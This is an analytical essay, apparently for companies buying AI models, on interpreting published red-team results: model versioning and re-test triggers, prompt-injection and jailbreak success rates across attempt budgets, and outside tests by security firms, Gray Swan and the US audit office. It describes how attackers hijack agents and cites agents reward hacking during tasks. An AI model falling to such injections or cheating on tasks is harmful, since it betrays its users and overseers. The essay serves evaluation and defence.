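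A hash identifies the version the customer asked for, but it doesn't prove that the host ran that version, because the customer never sees the files and can't recompute the hash. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can verify that the served version is identical to the tested one, but this is true only if Replicate reports honestly. They don't accept the same assurance from an API that returns a model name with a date.

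A hash covers only the files used to compute it, so a filter or routing rule outside those files can change while the hash stays the same. Developers who keep their weights secret could still publish a hash without revealing the weights, and an auditor with access to the servers could then confirm that the deployed weights match it. This would be a large improvement on identifying the model by a family name like gpt-5-main.

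A hash can tie a published test to the model being served only if that model has a fixed version. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses an imaginary assistant called CodeBot to illustrate the usual sequence, in which developers freeze a model, test it and then release it. A model that kept learning from its users would have no frozen version to return to, and each customer might be using a version that no red team had tested.

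### Triggers for disclosure and re-testing

The EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice impose duties for "material" or "substantial" changes but don't clearly define those terms. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing them with three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
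| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, routing or tools | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most valuable of these for buyers because it covers changes to filters and prompts, which published model names don't reflect. It is also simple to apply, because a provider knows when it has replaced a classifier. But if regulators read it literally, a system prompt containing the date would trigger it every day. Exempting automatically updated fields would be sensible, even though *The Date You Didn't Set* suggests that those fields can affect refusals.

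The list of components omits quantization, which Abraham and Bucknall class as a change to the model. A host that lowered a model's precision would therefore have to report it only if the model's behaviour changed enough to meet one of the other triggers. This looks like an oversight, since Abraham and Bucknall criticise six hosts for not disclosing precision.

The capability and drift triggers depend on thresholds, for which the paper gives only illustrative numbers. It also doesn't specify which earlier version a provider should compare a new release with. For buyers, the only sensible baseline is the version in the published report. Suppose the threshold is a rise of five percentage points in attack success rate, and each of ten releases adds two points. If the provider compares each release with the previous one, none crosses the threshold, even though the rate ends up 20 points higher.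 If the provider compares each release with the version in the report, the third crosses it.

A provider could also train its models to do well on the reference prompts while they got worse on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Providers will also object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. Their objection is reasonable for small changes, since most of these harm nobody, and a rule that made every bug fix expensive would delay fixes to safety problems.

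But good earlier results probably don't excuse a provider from re-testing a model after an update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, presents theoretical and experimental evidence that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update. If that is right, a model can pass every test before the update and fail afterwards, without any warning in the earlier results.

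Customers can do some of this themselves. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers who rely on a hosted model attach a small set of probes to their papers, for example to check that the model still refuses certain requests. A company could run similar probes on the day it signs the contract and every month afterwards. The probes would not tie the model to the developer's red-team test, but they would show the company when its own evidence was out of date.

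### OpenAI's cards for updated models

OpenAI already publishes much of what a capability trigger would require. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, which by its own measure reduced poor responses by 65 to 80 percent. It published the safety results on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which identifies the older model as the August 15 version. The update helped users, but they had the new model for 24 days before OpenAI published those results.

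When OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT in August 2026, it repeated its jailbreak and prompt-injection tests and found that both models performed about the same as their predecessors. It ran the jailbreak tests without the full set of production safeguards, so they measure only part of the protection a customer gets. The scores for older models came from the latest versions of those models, and OpenAI warned that they might differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Two system cards may therefore give different but correct scores for the same model name.

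OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October for the versions entering ChatGPT, has separate sections on jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, and prompt injection. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that both models resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, however many tries the attacker had. They did slightly worse than their September versions, though the difference could be chance. On the same site, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* gives scores of 97.13 percent for Sol and 95.80 percent for Luna against indirect prompt injection.

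GPT-6 Luna did not improve on every test. On a test of whether the model lets users under 18 become emotionally dependent on it, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to 华尔街见闻. A buyer who assumed the old result still applied would have missed the drop, which is a good reason to repeat the whole set of tests and not only the jailbreak tests.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 26 October 2026 for GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI has therefore been repeating its red-team tests, at least for larger updates like this one.

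The labels are weaker. The reporting on GPT-6 contrasts October versions with September ones, much as OpenAI had labelled GPT-5.6 Sol by month. A month may distinguish two lines on a chart, but a developer needs an identifier that a program can call. A month can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum, dated 29 October, for another update to GPT-6 Luna, so "the October version" of Luna soon had two possible meanings.

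Some of the cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), of 17 November, also have a dated change log. In the log for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recorded on 22 September that it had corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. The log lets a buyer see that a number has changed since they copied it into a risk assessment. However, these logs record changes to the document, and a company can keep one accurately while the model served under the same name changes.

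Buyers also have to check which of OpenAI's products a card covers. The October release changed the models in ChatGPT's ordinary chat but not those in Work or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If a company's programmers use Codex and everyone else uses ChatGPT, the company may be using two versions of GPT-6 Sol, and the October results would apply to only one.

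## Claude Opus 4.5: how attempts and setup change the figure

A buyer who knows exactly which snapshot a developer tested still doesn't know how well it resists attack. The version was clear for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Developers could call it by a dated name, claude-opus-4-5-20251101, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that its results generally came from the final, deployed model. Yet on launch day Anthropic published attack success rates for this model of 0, 4.7, 10, 33.6 and 63 percent, among others.

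Anthropic claimed in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, that the model was "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". A bar chart below the claim showed attack success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reported the chart's figures for Opus 4.5 as 4.7, 33.6 and 63.0 percent. The rates were 12.6, 58.2 and 87.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and 12.5, 60.7 and 92.0 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

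The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets at each scenario. A model resists a scenario only if every attempt within the budget fails, so a larger budget can raise the attack success rate but never lower it.

### Where the 4.7 percent comes from

The three figures for Opus 4.5 come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built from a public contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper behind the benchmark, reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models with simulated tools, in 44 scenarios, and that Gray Swan kept 4,700 of the attacks that worked. Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with a subset that had succeeded against several models.

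The 4.7 percent is therefore the success rate of attacks that Gray Swan picked for their strength. Willison's reading of the chart, that single attempts at prompt injection still work one time in twenty, holds only for attacks like these, and an agent reading ordinary web pages would rarely meet one. But nobody rewrote the attacks after seeing how Opus 4.5 responded. Anthropic warns in the same card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

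The card has two charts for this benchmark. One covers only indirect prompt injections, which a third party hides in material the model reads. The other adds direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. The launch chart's title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which doesn't make clear whether direct attacks are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the 4.7 percent just after remarking that direct attacks still often worked. The 63.0 percent almost certainly includes direct attacks, because Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5 percent for Opus 4.5 after 100 indirect attempts in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

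A company whose agent reads strangers' emails but takes orders only from its own staff mainly needs the success rate for indirect injections. It can't estimate that rate from the combined rate for direct and indirect attacks. In Gray Swan's contest, indirect injections worked 27.1 percent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 percent. By the time of the Opus 4.5 card, direct attacks worked more often than indirect ones, and including them raised the rates for all the models tested.

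Anthropic had also changed the benchmark by February. As it explained beneath the new chart, it had stopped reporting direct attacks and had worked with Gray Swan to correct grading errors. A reader who compared the November figure for Opus 4.5 with the February figure for Opus 4.6 would see the rate after 100 attempts fall from 63.0 to 14.8 percent. With the same attacks and grading, the rate fell from 16.5 to 14.8 percent.

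### A wrong label in VentureBeat's table

VentureBeat compared the Opus 4.5 card with OpenAI's cards in a table for security buyers. The table lists 4.7 percent as the model's attack success rate in coding after one attempt. The article's text also places all three figures "in coding environments" and attributes them to Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Later, the article gives the same 4.7 percent as the result on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

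The second label is correct. The card reports a separate coding test that did use Shade. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers, the attacker succeeded on 0.3 percent of single attempts and had reached 10.0 percent of its goals after 200 attempts. In standard mode, the figures were 0.7 and 17.5 percent.

VentureBeat's own article reports a roughly sevenfold improvement in coding for Opus 4.5 over Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and cheaper Anthropic model. That claim fits only the correct coding figures. After 200 attempts, Sonnet 4.5's rate was 70.0 percent, seven times the 10.0 percent for Opus 4.5. If the rate for Opus 4.5 had been 63.0 percent, there would have been hardly any improvement.

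The mistake is easy to make because Gray Swan supplied both tests, Anthropic describes them within four pages of each other, and both sets of results rise with the number of attempts. But the wrong label made Opus 4.5 look about sixteen times as easy to hijack in coding, on a single attempt, as Anthropic had found. A bank choosing a coding assistant might have rejected the model as a result. A company building an agent to handle refunds might have ignored the figure as irrelevant, although it came from the test closest to its own product. Anyone who copied the table into a slide would have passed on the error, with no sign that anything was wrong.

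Other reporters kept the label but shortened the explanation of what it means. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* correctly attributes the numbers to a Gray Swan benchmark. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports that attackers who used 100 "very strong" injections had a success rate of 63 percent. That figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 100 injections succeeded. On average, about five in 100 injections worked, but a reader could easily conclude that 63 did.

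### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 4.7 percent, that chance is 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The reported rate was a little lower than this after ten attempts and far lower after a hundred.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose 63 percent of them can be broken, with a 7.5 percent chance per attempt, and the rest cannot. The average chance on one attempt is then 0.63 × 0.075, or 4.7 percent. After ten attempts, the share of scenarios broken is 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰), or 34 percent. After a hundred, nearly every scenario that can be broken has been, so the share levels off at 63 percent.

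On this account, further attempts would be useless, and a buyer should find out which scenarios are in the vulnerable 63 percent. But the close match is weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can fit many sets of three points. Another account, with one more adjustable number, fits about as well. In this one, 55 percent of scenarios have an 8.4 percent chance of breaking on each attempt, and the other 45 percent have a 0.2 percent chance.

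| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | Not reported |
| All scenarios equally weak | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 63% breakable, the rest safe | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 55% weak, the rest slightly weak | 4.7% | 33% | 63% | 94% |

The last two rows nearly match up to a hundred attempts and then diverge. A buyer therefore can't tell from the published results whether the other 37 percent of scenarios are safe or would only take longer to break.

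There is better evidence that the weakness is uneven, because the coding test shows the same pattern. If every goal had been equally exposed, a success rate of 0.3 percent per attempt would have grown to about 45 percent after 200 attempts, but the result was 10.0 percent. Sonnet 4.5 shows the pattern more starkly. In extended thinking mode, 17.7 percent of single attempts worked, so if the goals had been equally exposed, 200 attempts would almost certainly have achieved any given one. Yet all 200 attempts failed for 30 percent of the goals, even though Shade adapts its attacks as it goes.

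The number of attempts a buyer should look at depends on the attacker. Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents each read the page once and 0.3 percent follow the instruction, the attacker controls 30 of them. An attacker targeting one company can try many variations, so the rates after 100 or 200 attempts matter more for that company. VentureBeat illustrates the difference by comparing a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each with a state that runs thousands of variations against a single target.

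Two hundred attempts may still be more than many attackers get. Wang and colleagues argue that realistic tests should limit the number of queries, because providers can ban users and patch the flaws they find. This argument is good when the attacker is the user, but weaker for indirect injection, since the attacker doesn't need an account with the victim and can test attacks elsewhere first.

### What 0 percent after 200 attempts supports

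The 0 percent comes from a computer-use test, in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. With the model's extended thinking on, Shade failed at every goal in 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the model had "fully saturated" the benchmark, meaning the test could no longer register improvement.

Kaur's calculation for clean runs has a shortcut, the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no successes, we can rule out success rates above about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

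To apply the rule we need *n*, and the card doesn't give the number of goals, but we can estimate it from the percentages. After 200 attempts, the computer-use rates in the card are 0, 14.3, 28.6, 85.7 and 92.9 percent, which are 0, 2, 4, 12 and 13 fourteenths. There were probably 14 goals with 200 attempts at each, for a total of 2,800 attempts. The single-attempt rates also fit this total. For example, the 0.71 percent for standard mode is 20 successes in 2,800.

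If *n* is 2,800, the number of attempts, the upper bound is about 0.1 percent. If *n* is 14, the number of goals, the bound is about 20 percent. The second is much closer to what the test can support, because the attempts are not independent. All 200 attempts at a goal involve the same task and tools, so a model that recognises the trick once will probably recognise it again. An adaptive attacker's attempts also build on one another.

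The result is therefore good evidence that this attacker, with 200 tries, would achieve fewer than about one in five goals of this kind. Even this conclusion assumes that the 14 goals were a random sample of what attackers want, and nothing in the card suggests they were.

The bound also applies only to the attacker in the test. Because Opus 4.5 had saturated the benchmark, Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade and published new results for the model in February 2026. When the model used extended thinking and had no added safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded on 28.0 percent of single attempts. After 200 attempts, it had reached 11 of its 14 goals, or 78.6 percent. The figure published about ten weeks earlier, for the same model in the same kind of setting, was 0 percent.

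Neither figure is wrong, and Anthropic disclosed the change of attacker and also reported results from the old one. It expects attacks in real use to succeed less often. Gray Swan had optimised the new attacker against Claude, and in its simplified scenarios the model could always find the planted instruction. Those are good reasons not to read 78.6 percent as a forecast. But the "0 percent after 200 attempts" that a buyer might have entered in a December risk assessment depended heavily on one attacker's skill.

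VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that "that same attack" succeeded 78.6 percent of the time in a graphical interface. These were separate tests, and only the computer-use test used the stronger attacker. The original attacker also succeeded 0 percent of the time in computer use against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Much of the contrast that VentureBeat attributed to the setting therefore came from the attacker.

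### Tools, thinking and safeguards

The table lists Anthropic's Shade results for Opus 4.5 from the two system cards. The attack success rate after 200 attempts is the share of goals for which at least one attempt worked.

| Setting | Thinking mode | Added safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Standard | No | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Coding | Extended | No | 0.3% | 10.0% |
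| Coding | Extended | Yes | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Computer use, original attacker | Standard | No | 0.71% | 28.6% |
| Computer use, original attacker | Standard | Yes | 0.32% | 14.3% |
| Computer use, original attacker | Extended | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Extended | No | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Extended | Yes | 17.3% | 64.3% |

Extended thinking seems to help in both settings, though the computer-use evidence is thin because the drop from 28.6 percent to 0 is a difference of only four goals. If the mode made no difference and attacks achieved each of four goals in only one of the two modes, all four successes would occur in the same mode one time in eight. The coding results for both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that extended thinking helps.

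In the browser, however, extended thinking didn't help Opus 4.5. For the February card, Anthropic gave an attacker ten tries at each of 389 browser scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 18.77 percent of them with extended thinking and 16.20 percent without, a difference of ten scenarios. That difference may be chance, but a customer can't assume that turning on extended thinking will protect a different kind of agent.

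Safeguards around the model made a much larger difference in the browser. Anthropic released new safeguards for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model act in a user's browser, at the same time as Opus 4.5. It reported that prompt injections succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 percent with the extension's old safeguards and 1.4 percent with the new ones. It counted only injections that the model encountered, and wrote that a rate of about 1 percent "still represents meaningful risk".

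In the 389-scenario test, those new safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.5 in standard mode from 16.20 to 1.03 percent. Sonnet 4.5, an older model, was far easier to hijack than Opus 4.5 when neither had the safeguards, but with them its rate was 1.54 percent. That is about a tenth of the rate for Opus 4.5 without them.

Safeguards were less effective in the computer-use tests, where the stronger attacker still succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 9 of 14 goals. In the November test, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking did slightly worse with safeguards, with attacks succeeding on 92.9 percent of goals compared with 85.7 percent without them. The difference is one goal, and 14 goals are probably too few to measure such small effects.

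The refusal rate for malicious requests depends just as much on setup. Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each with the tools of Claude Code, its coding agent, and Opus 4.5 refused 77.80 percent of them. When Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt and a reminder to check whether each file was malicious, the model refused 97.35 percent. In a different test, it refused all 150 malicious coding requests without added safeguards. A salesperson could therefore truthfully quote a refusal rate of 78, 97 or 100 percent for malicious coding requests.

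A company that builds its own agent on the API can turn on extended thinking, but answers will be slower and use more tokens. As with Opus 4.8, the agent doesn't automatically get the safeguards in Anthropic's own products, such as the Chrome extension's detection classifier or the added instructions in Claude Code. Its tools will also differ from those in the tests, and an attacker has more to gain from an agent that can both read private data and send messages.

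The best starting point for such a company is the figure for the closest setting, in the thinking mode it plans to use, without added safeguards. For a coding agent in standard mode, that figure is 17.5 percent after 200 attempts, not 0. The company then needs to test its own product. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both in a realistic deployment and one at a time, because a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another. Because Anthropic publishes results with and without safeguards, outsiders can do part of that check themselves.

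### Comparing one developer's figures with another's

In VentureBeat's table, the row for a single coding attempt lists 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 5 percent for o1. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark, and the GPT-5 figure comes from security firms' attacks on the model before OpenAI patched it. The o1 figure is its rate of producing malicious code. Although the table presents such figures for comparison, VentureBeat acknowledges later in the article that o1's 5 percent and Opus 4.5's 0 percent in computer use "are not measuring the same thing".

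A buyer can't substitute one developer's single-attempt rate for another's 100-attempt rate, even if both used the same attacks. Suppose a rival reports 5 percent on one attempt. If 5 percent of its scenarios always break and the others never do, the rate after 100 attempts is still 5 percent. If every scenario has a 5 percent chance of breaking on each attempt, the rate is 99.4 percent. A buyer who has only the single-attempt rate can't tell where in that range the rival's model falls. Comparing two single-attempt rates isn't safe either, because those for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking range from 0 to 28.0 percent, depending on the test.

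The launch chart avoids these problems, because it gives results for all the models on one benchmark with the same attempt budgets. It supports Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.5 was harder to trick than its main rivals, at least with these attacks. How large the lead looks depends on the budget. After one attempt, the rate for GPT-5.1 was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5, and after a hundred it was 1.4 times. In percentage points, the gap grew from 7.9 to 24.8. VentureBeat's statement that the model's advantage "compounds" with repeated attempts is therefore true of the difference but not of the ratio. (VentureBeat also gives GPT-5.1 a rate of 21.9 percent on this benchmark, where Anthropic's chart has 12.6 for GPT-5.1 Thinking.)

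Using the same attacker doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes how Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with injections written by Shade. The report advises caution when comparing models, partly because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. Such training may make other companies' models look safer than they are.

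Developers still publish very different amounts of detail. After Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, VentureBeat compared the main companies' documents again. Anthropic reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers, and gave results at more than one attempt budget for the first three. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score, for connectors. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

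The number of attempts allowed has also changed since then. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder reports a Gray Swan test in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell to 2.0 percent, from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.5 launch chart used a different benchmark, so the drop from 33.6 percent after ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0 percent after 15 for Opus 5 doesn't measure progress between the models. A buyer might also convert GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13 percent against indirect prompt injection into a 2.87 percent attack success rate and rank that model just behind Opus 5, without knowing whether the two tests shared any attacks or allowed the same number of attempts.

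Developers could instead publish results from a shared test, and they have begun to work on one. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. The paper's authors include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

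## Tests published by outsiders: security firms, Gray Swan and the US audit office

Developers choose which tests go into their system cards, and buyers can rarely compare one company's figures with another's. Outside testers can run the same test on every model, and they have no stake in a model's launch. But they often test something other than the product a buyer would use, and many of them sell AI security.

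### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost much less to train. On January 31, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a security test of it. Cisco, best known for networking equipment, also sells AI security software and, according to SecurityWeek, bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence in 2024.

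Cisco drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and attacked R1 with an automated jailbreaking method. The attack succeeded with all 50. It also tested five other models. Futurism gives an attack success rate of 96 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 percent for o1.

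Fifty prompts are enough to show that R1 was very weak against this attack. It failed on all 50, which a model with a 94 percent failure rate would do only about one time in 22, so a much lower rate is unlikely. But 50 prompts are too few to rank all the models. Llama resisted only two attacks, and if it and R1 were equally weak, both of those successes would have been Llama's about one time in four. The five-prompt gap between o1 and Claude could also be due to chance. The test does support a large difference between R1 and Llama on one side and o1 and Claude on the other.

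A buyer also can't tell from the 100 percent figure how dangerous the answers were. Cisco's sample covered six categories, including cybercrime and misinformation, and Cisco counted each success the same.

Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's "chatbot" apparently had big holes in its safeguards, but Cisco had written about R1, the model the chatbot is built around. Other companies can download R1 and build their own products, with or without filters. Cisco's figure is a reasonable warning for a company that plans to run R1 with no added protection, but it could greatly overstate the danger for someone using a finished product with a good safety classifier.

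Cisco's alarming result could be right even though the company had something to gain from it. *Security Stress Test*, published by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98 to 100 percent of the time. The topics included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, so these successes are harder to dismiss as trivial.

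In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's own researchers Conley and Chang (2026) later tested closed models, whose weights the developers keep private, with both single prompts and longer conversations. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently. Conley and Chang warn that a success rate from single prompts may not be enough for a security decision.

### GPT-5 with and without a system prompt

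SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* on 8 August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. SPLX is a security company that sells red-teaming and a product called Prompt Hardening, which rewrites a system prompt to make the model harder to attack. The company ran more than 1,000 hostile prompts against GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o.

CyberInsider describes three setups for GPT-5: one with no system prompt, one with a basic prompt from OpenAI and one with a prompt hardened by SPLX's product. Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* gives the overall scores, where 100 is best.

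| Setup | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 11 | 29 |
| Basic system prompt | 57 | 81 |
| System prompt hardened by SPLX | 55 | 97 |

The first score, 11, made the headlines. It means that 89 percent of attacks succeeded, and CyberScoop wrote that GPT-5 "completely fails on core security and safety metrics". But that test used no system prompt, and ChatGPT has one, so its subscribers never use the setup that was tested. A developer can call the API without a system prompt, though a company building a customer-service bot would almost certainly write some instructions. iHLS's *Security Testing Reveals Major Vulnerabilities in GPT-5's Default Configuration* reports that a basic system prompt cut the attack success rate from 89 to 43 percent. That is still a bad result, though a finished product may have filters that reduce the rate further.

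SPLX acknowledged this at the top of its post, where it wrote that the results showed how much a model's behaviour depended on the "infrastructure" around it. The press coverage focused mostly on the setup that few buyers would use.

Some of the failures may also be less alarming than the word "jailbreak" suggests. One of SPLX's categories is "business alignment", which presumably covers following a customer's rules about what the bot should discuss. A model with no system prompt hasn't received any such rules, so it will do badly in this category even if it reliably refuses to help with weapons.

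The test also advertises SPLX's product, since SPLX sells a remedy for the weakness it found. The remedy appears to work very well for GPT-4o, raising its score from 81 to 97. GPT-5 scored two points lower with the hardened prompt than with the basic one, a difference that could be chance with about 1,000 prompts. SPLX nonetheless wrote that its product brought GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", especially in security and business alignment. This could be consistent with the lower score if those categories improved while others got worse, but a buyer who read only the takeaways would expect a clear overall gain. SPLX wrote both the attacks and the defence, and a defence tends to do best against attacks its makers know.

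The comparison between the models is more useful. GPT-4o scored 18, 24 and 42 points higher than GPT-5 in the three setups, differences too large to attribute to chance. A company planning to switch to GPT-5 on launch day would have had good reason to wait and run its own tests.

### A contest in which every model broke

Cisco and SPLX each used one team's attacks. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark instead came from a public contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. Almost 2,000 people took part, and they broke all 22 models over 1.8 million attempts.

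The contestants made about 82,000 attempts per model on average, so every model was almost certain to be broken. A model that failed on average only once in 10,000 independent attempts would have had less than one chance in 3,000 of withstanding that many. The fact that every model was broken therefore doesn't distinguish between models with very different levels of protection. For that, a buyer needs the rate at which attacks succeeded against each one.

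A contest has a great advantage over a fixed list of prompts because people competing for money keep inventing attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website where the company publishes its test results, reports more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. Contestants don't know which company's model they are attacking, so they can't single out a brand they dislike. The institute is a government body and has no filter or test to sell.

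A contest has to reward a result that a judge can recognise quickly, and contestants will look for the easiest way to produce it. Gray Swan's contest also gave the models simulated tools, so it measured their behaviour only in a test environment. A bank's payment agent might have an approval step that stops the same attack, or it might have access to more dangerous tools.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

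Results from a contest or a launch-week test soon go out of date. Gray Swan set up its tracker to test new models as they come out. In early December 2026, it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, with attacks drawn from the company's contests. Some benchmarks measure whether safeguards stop people from misusing a model, and others how agents behave when nobody is attacking them.

The table gives results for three models from November 2026. The figures for chemical and biological weapons are the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged across 25 scenarios.

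| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These results are much closer to what a buyer needs than a set of system cards from different companies, because one tester applied the same measure to rival models. The report on GPT-6.2 Astra is dated 17 November, the same day as OpenAI's own system card. On these tests, jailbreaks for chemical weapons worked about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon as against Astra, and Neon cheated ten times as often.

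Small gaps need more caution. If Gray Swan made 1,000 independent attempts against each OpenAI model, the difference between 1.4 and 2.3 percent could easily be due to chance, but with 10,000 attempts it almost certainly would not be. All the misuse figures are also for a single attempt, and the results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed that nobody can work out what a persistent attacker would achieve from a single-attempt figure.

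Gray Swan's coverage is also uneven. It says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result, but it lists 16 results for Astra, nine for Sol and eight for Neon. The two weapons benchmarks cover 54 models and the reward-hacking benchmark covers 20. Buyers therefore can't assume that a model passed a test if no result is listed.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. When a list is public, as HarmBench is, a developer can train a model to refuse the listed prompts without making it safer against new ones. But outsiders can't inspect private items. Chouldechova and colleagues could challenge another study's list of forbidden requests only because they could read it. Buyers have to trust Gray Swan's judgement about what is dangerous and whether an answer would really help someone cause harm.

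The latest contest on the site, held from 16 to 27 November, adds results from human attackers to these automated ones. It drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 2.8 percent of them. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent, and highest for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 percent. Only 1,179 contestants succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8 percent therefore combines skilled attackers with more than 3,000 people who never succeeded, so a company worried about experts can expect them to succeed more often than that.

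Gray Swan also works with the companies it ranks. Anthropic has used Gray Swan's attacks in several system cards, OpenAI reported a jailbreaking test of o1 from Gray Swan's site, and staff of both developers have written a paper with Gray Swan's researchers. A credit for Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark appears in the tracker's change log for 2 December. A tester that depends on developers for work and access has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

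There is some evidence that Gray Swan does not test its clients' models leniently. When Anthropic asked for a stronger attacker, Gray Swan built the one that did much better against Claude Opus 4.5 in computer use, and Anthropic published the result. The tracker also has an independence policy.

Gray Swan's own products may create a more direct conflict of interest. The same change log lists prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is Gray Swan's name for models it has trained to resist attack. If this is one of them, the company has tested its own product with its own private benchmark, much as SPLX tested its own system prompt. The result may be fair, but buyers would have more reason to believe it if someone else had run the test.

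### Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress and sells no AI products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the office how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy.

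GAO tested each of the four chatbots once, in spring 2026. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about building a bomb to cause mass casualties and two to one about attacking the electrical grid. In its report, GAO calls them Platforms A to D and does not disclose which is which.

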